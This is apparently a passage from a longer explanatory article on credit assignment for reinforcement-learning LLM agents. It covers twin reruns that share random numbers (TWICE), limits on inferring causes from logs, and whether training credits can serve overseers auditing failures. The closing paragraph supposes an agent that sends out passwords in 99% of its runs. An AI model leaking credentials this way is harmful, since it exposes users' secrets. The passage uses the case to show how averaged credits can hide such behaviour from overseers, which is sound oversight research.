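The model can choose its next token by adding a random number to the logit of each possible token and picking the highest total. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 2.0 and "Rome" 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.1. The model picks Rome, whose total is 2.6 to Paris's 2.3. After a slightly different query, the logits might be 2.1 and 1.4. With the same random numbers, the model still picks Rome, by 2.5 to 2.4. With fresh random numbers, it could easily have picked Paris, even though the change to the query hardly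 mattered.

To assign credit to a turn, TWICE has the policy write an alternative turn and then continues the run with the original random numbers. The credit is the reward of the original run minus the reward of the new run, called the "twin". TWICE assigns each random number to a particular turn, line and position in the line, so a longer alternative doesn't shift the numbers for later turns.

Surio and colleagues estimated the advantage of each of 1,036 decisions from 128 reruns and checked the credits against these estimates. The table shows how often the credit had the wrong sign among decisions with an advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction. It also shows how often agents built on Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly after training, averaged over seven benchmarks.

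| Source of the credit | Wrong sign | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the run (GRPO) | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| One independent rerun (CRR) | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| Independent reruns before and after each turn (VinePPO) | 18.6% | 40.8% |
| Twin with the same random numbers (TWICE) | 6.9% | 42.7% |

Ties explain part of the drop in wrong signs. During training, 71% of TWICE's comparisons were ties, compared with 48% for independent reruns. About 22% of TWICE's comparisons had the right sign, compared with about 30% for independent reruns. TWICE therefore gives fewer right credits as well as fewer wrong ones, but its ratio of right to wrong is about three to one, compared with less than three to two for independent reruns. This trade-off helps training because a tie has no effect, while a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. When Surio and colleagues removed only the shared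 random numbers, the share of correct answers fell from 42.7% to 41.2%, so sharing them accounts for 1.5 of the 5.3 percentage points TWICE gained over GRPO.

TWICE also shows credit shrinking as a policy becomes more predictable. The share of alternative turns identical to the original rose from 5.2% at the start of training to 29.4% at the end. An identical turn always gets zero credit, however important it was for the result.

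### A claim about one particular run

An independent rerun shows how often the agent would succeed with a different query. Surio and colleagues argue that a twin instead shows whether this particular run would have succeeded with that query. If the run succeeded and its twin failed, the original query was necessary for success, compared with that alternative. If the run failed and its twin succeeded, the alternative query would have been enough for the run to succeed.

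A claim about the original run needs the random numbers from that run. Comparing two new runs that share fresh random numbers improves the estimate of the average effect but provides no information specific to the original. The tools must also behave the same way in both runs. When Surio and colleagues made the search tool replace 30% of its passages at random, the credit was still right on average, but a paired run could fail just because it got worse passages.

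The claim also depends on how we match the random draws. In the example with u, suppose the agent still succeeds with A if u is below 0.6, but now succeeds with B if u is above 0.5. B still works half the time, and the average difference is still 0.1. But in a successful run with query A where u was 0.3, B would also have succeeded under the original rule and would have failed under the new one.

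Of the successful runs with A, 1/6 would have failed with B under the original rule, and 5/6 would have failed under the new one. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the formulas from the drug lawsuit give these values as the lower and upper limits on the probability of necessity. More independent reruns wouldn't narrow this range, but sharing random draws gives a single answer by adding a rule for what stays the same.

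For a computer program, the rule can at least describe something real. The agent used the recorded numbers, so developers can find out what the same program would have done after another query. But the answer also depends on how they chose to assign the numbers. Surio and colleagues could have used one sequence for the whole run, which would produce each response with the same probability but could give a different twin. When they tested this, the average correlation between the rewards of the original run and its twin fell from 0.57 to 0.29. They proved that the credit is right on average under any such scheme, as long as no random number is used twice in a run. Developers therefore have to state the scheme when they make a claim about a single run, but not when they describe an average effect.

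### Training credits as audit findings

Training already produces a score for each action, so an overseer might look for the cause of a failure by finding the action with the lowest score. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) tested how well this works in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

Zhang first checked whether reruns can identify the important steps. At 172 points in 43 runs, an agent continued 16 times from its original action and 16 times from each of four alternatives. Zhang then repeated the whole experiment, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.74, but their rank correlation across all 172 points was only 0.33. Within single runs, the median rank correlation was higher, at 0.60 in the 29 runs where Zhang could calculate it. Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

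Zhang then used a training credit to choose one of four steps in each of 30 failed runs. This credit depends on the probability a language model assigns to an action when given the run's outcome. At the chosen step, Zhang replaced the action with the alternative that had done best in the first set of reruns. In the second set, the agent succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often with the replacement than with the original action.

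The replacement actions helped, but the experiment doesn't show that the credit was better than chance at identifying the faulty step. When Zhang chose steps at random and replaced the actions in the same way, the success rate was only 3.3 points lower than when the credit was used to choose them (interval −2.1 to 13.3).

*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) points out a further problem with calculating credit from a log alone. If a failed run contains two errors, like the two deletions in the lost-records example, the log can't show whether either error alone was enough to cause the failure or both were needed. The paper's own training method therefore divides the blame by convention.

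Even the sign of an effect can be impossible to determine from a log. In a version of an example by Chenchen Zhang, an agent chooses between two buttons based on something the log doesn't record, and always succeeds. The left button might always work, while the right one would have failed whenever the agent pressed the left. Or the reverse might be true. The log is the same in both cases, but the left button is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

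A developer could reply that a training signal only has to improve the policy, which is a good defence of using it in training. Adding the same amount c to the credit of every action available at a step doesn't change the average update, because the added terms cancel out. In the two-action example, they sum to p × c(1 − p) + (1 − p) × c(−p) = 0.

Adding the same amount to every action's credit at one step doesn't change what the agent learns on average, but it can change how the steps rank. If the actions taken at two steps have credits of 0.1 and 0.3, adding 0.5 at the first step moves it ahead of the second. As Haiyue Zhang notes, useful learning therefore doesn't require the credits to rank steps correctly. Training also averages over thousands of runs, so GRPO can work even though nearly a third of its credits for important decisions have the wrong sign. An overseer investigating one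 incident can't rely on that averaging. For both reasons, an improvement in the trained agent is weak evidence that the credits identified the causes of success and failure in particular runs.

The reruns behind a credit can be more useful to an overseer than the credit itself. Developers could report the success rate after each action they tried, along with how often the policy chooses that action. For the agent that sends out passwords, the credit for doing so is −0.01. The report would show that the agent sends them in 99% of its runs, and that the reward is always 0 when it does and 1 when it doesn't.
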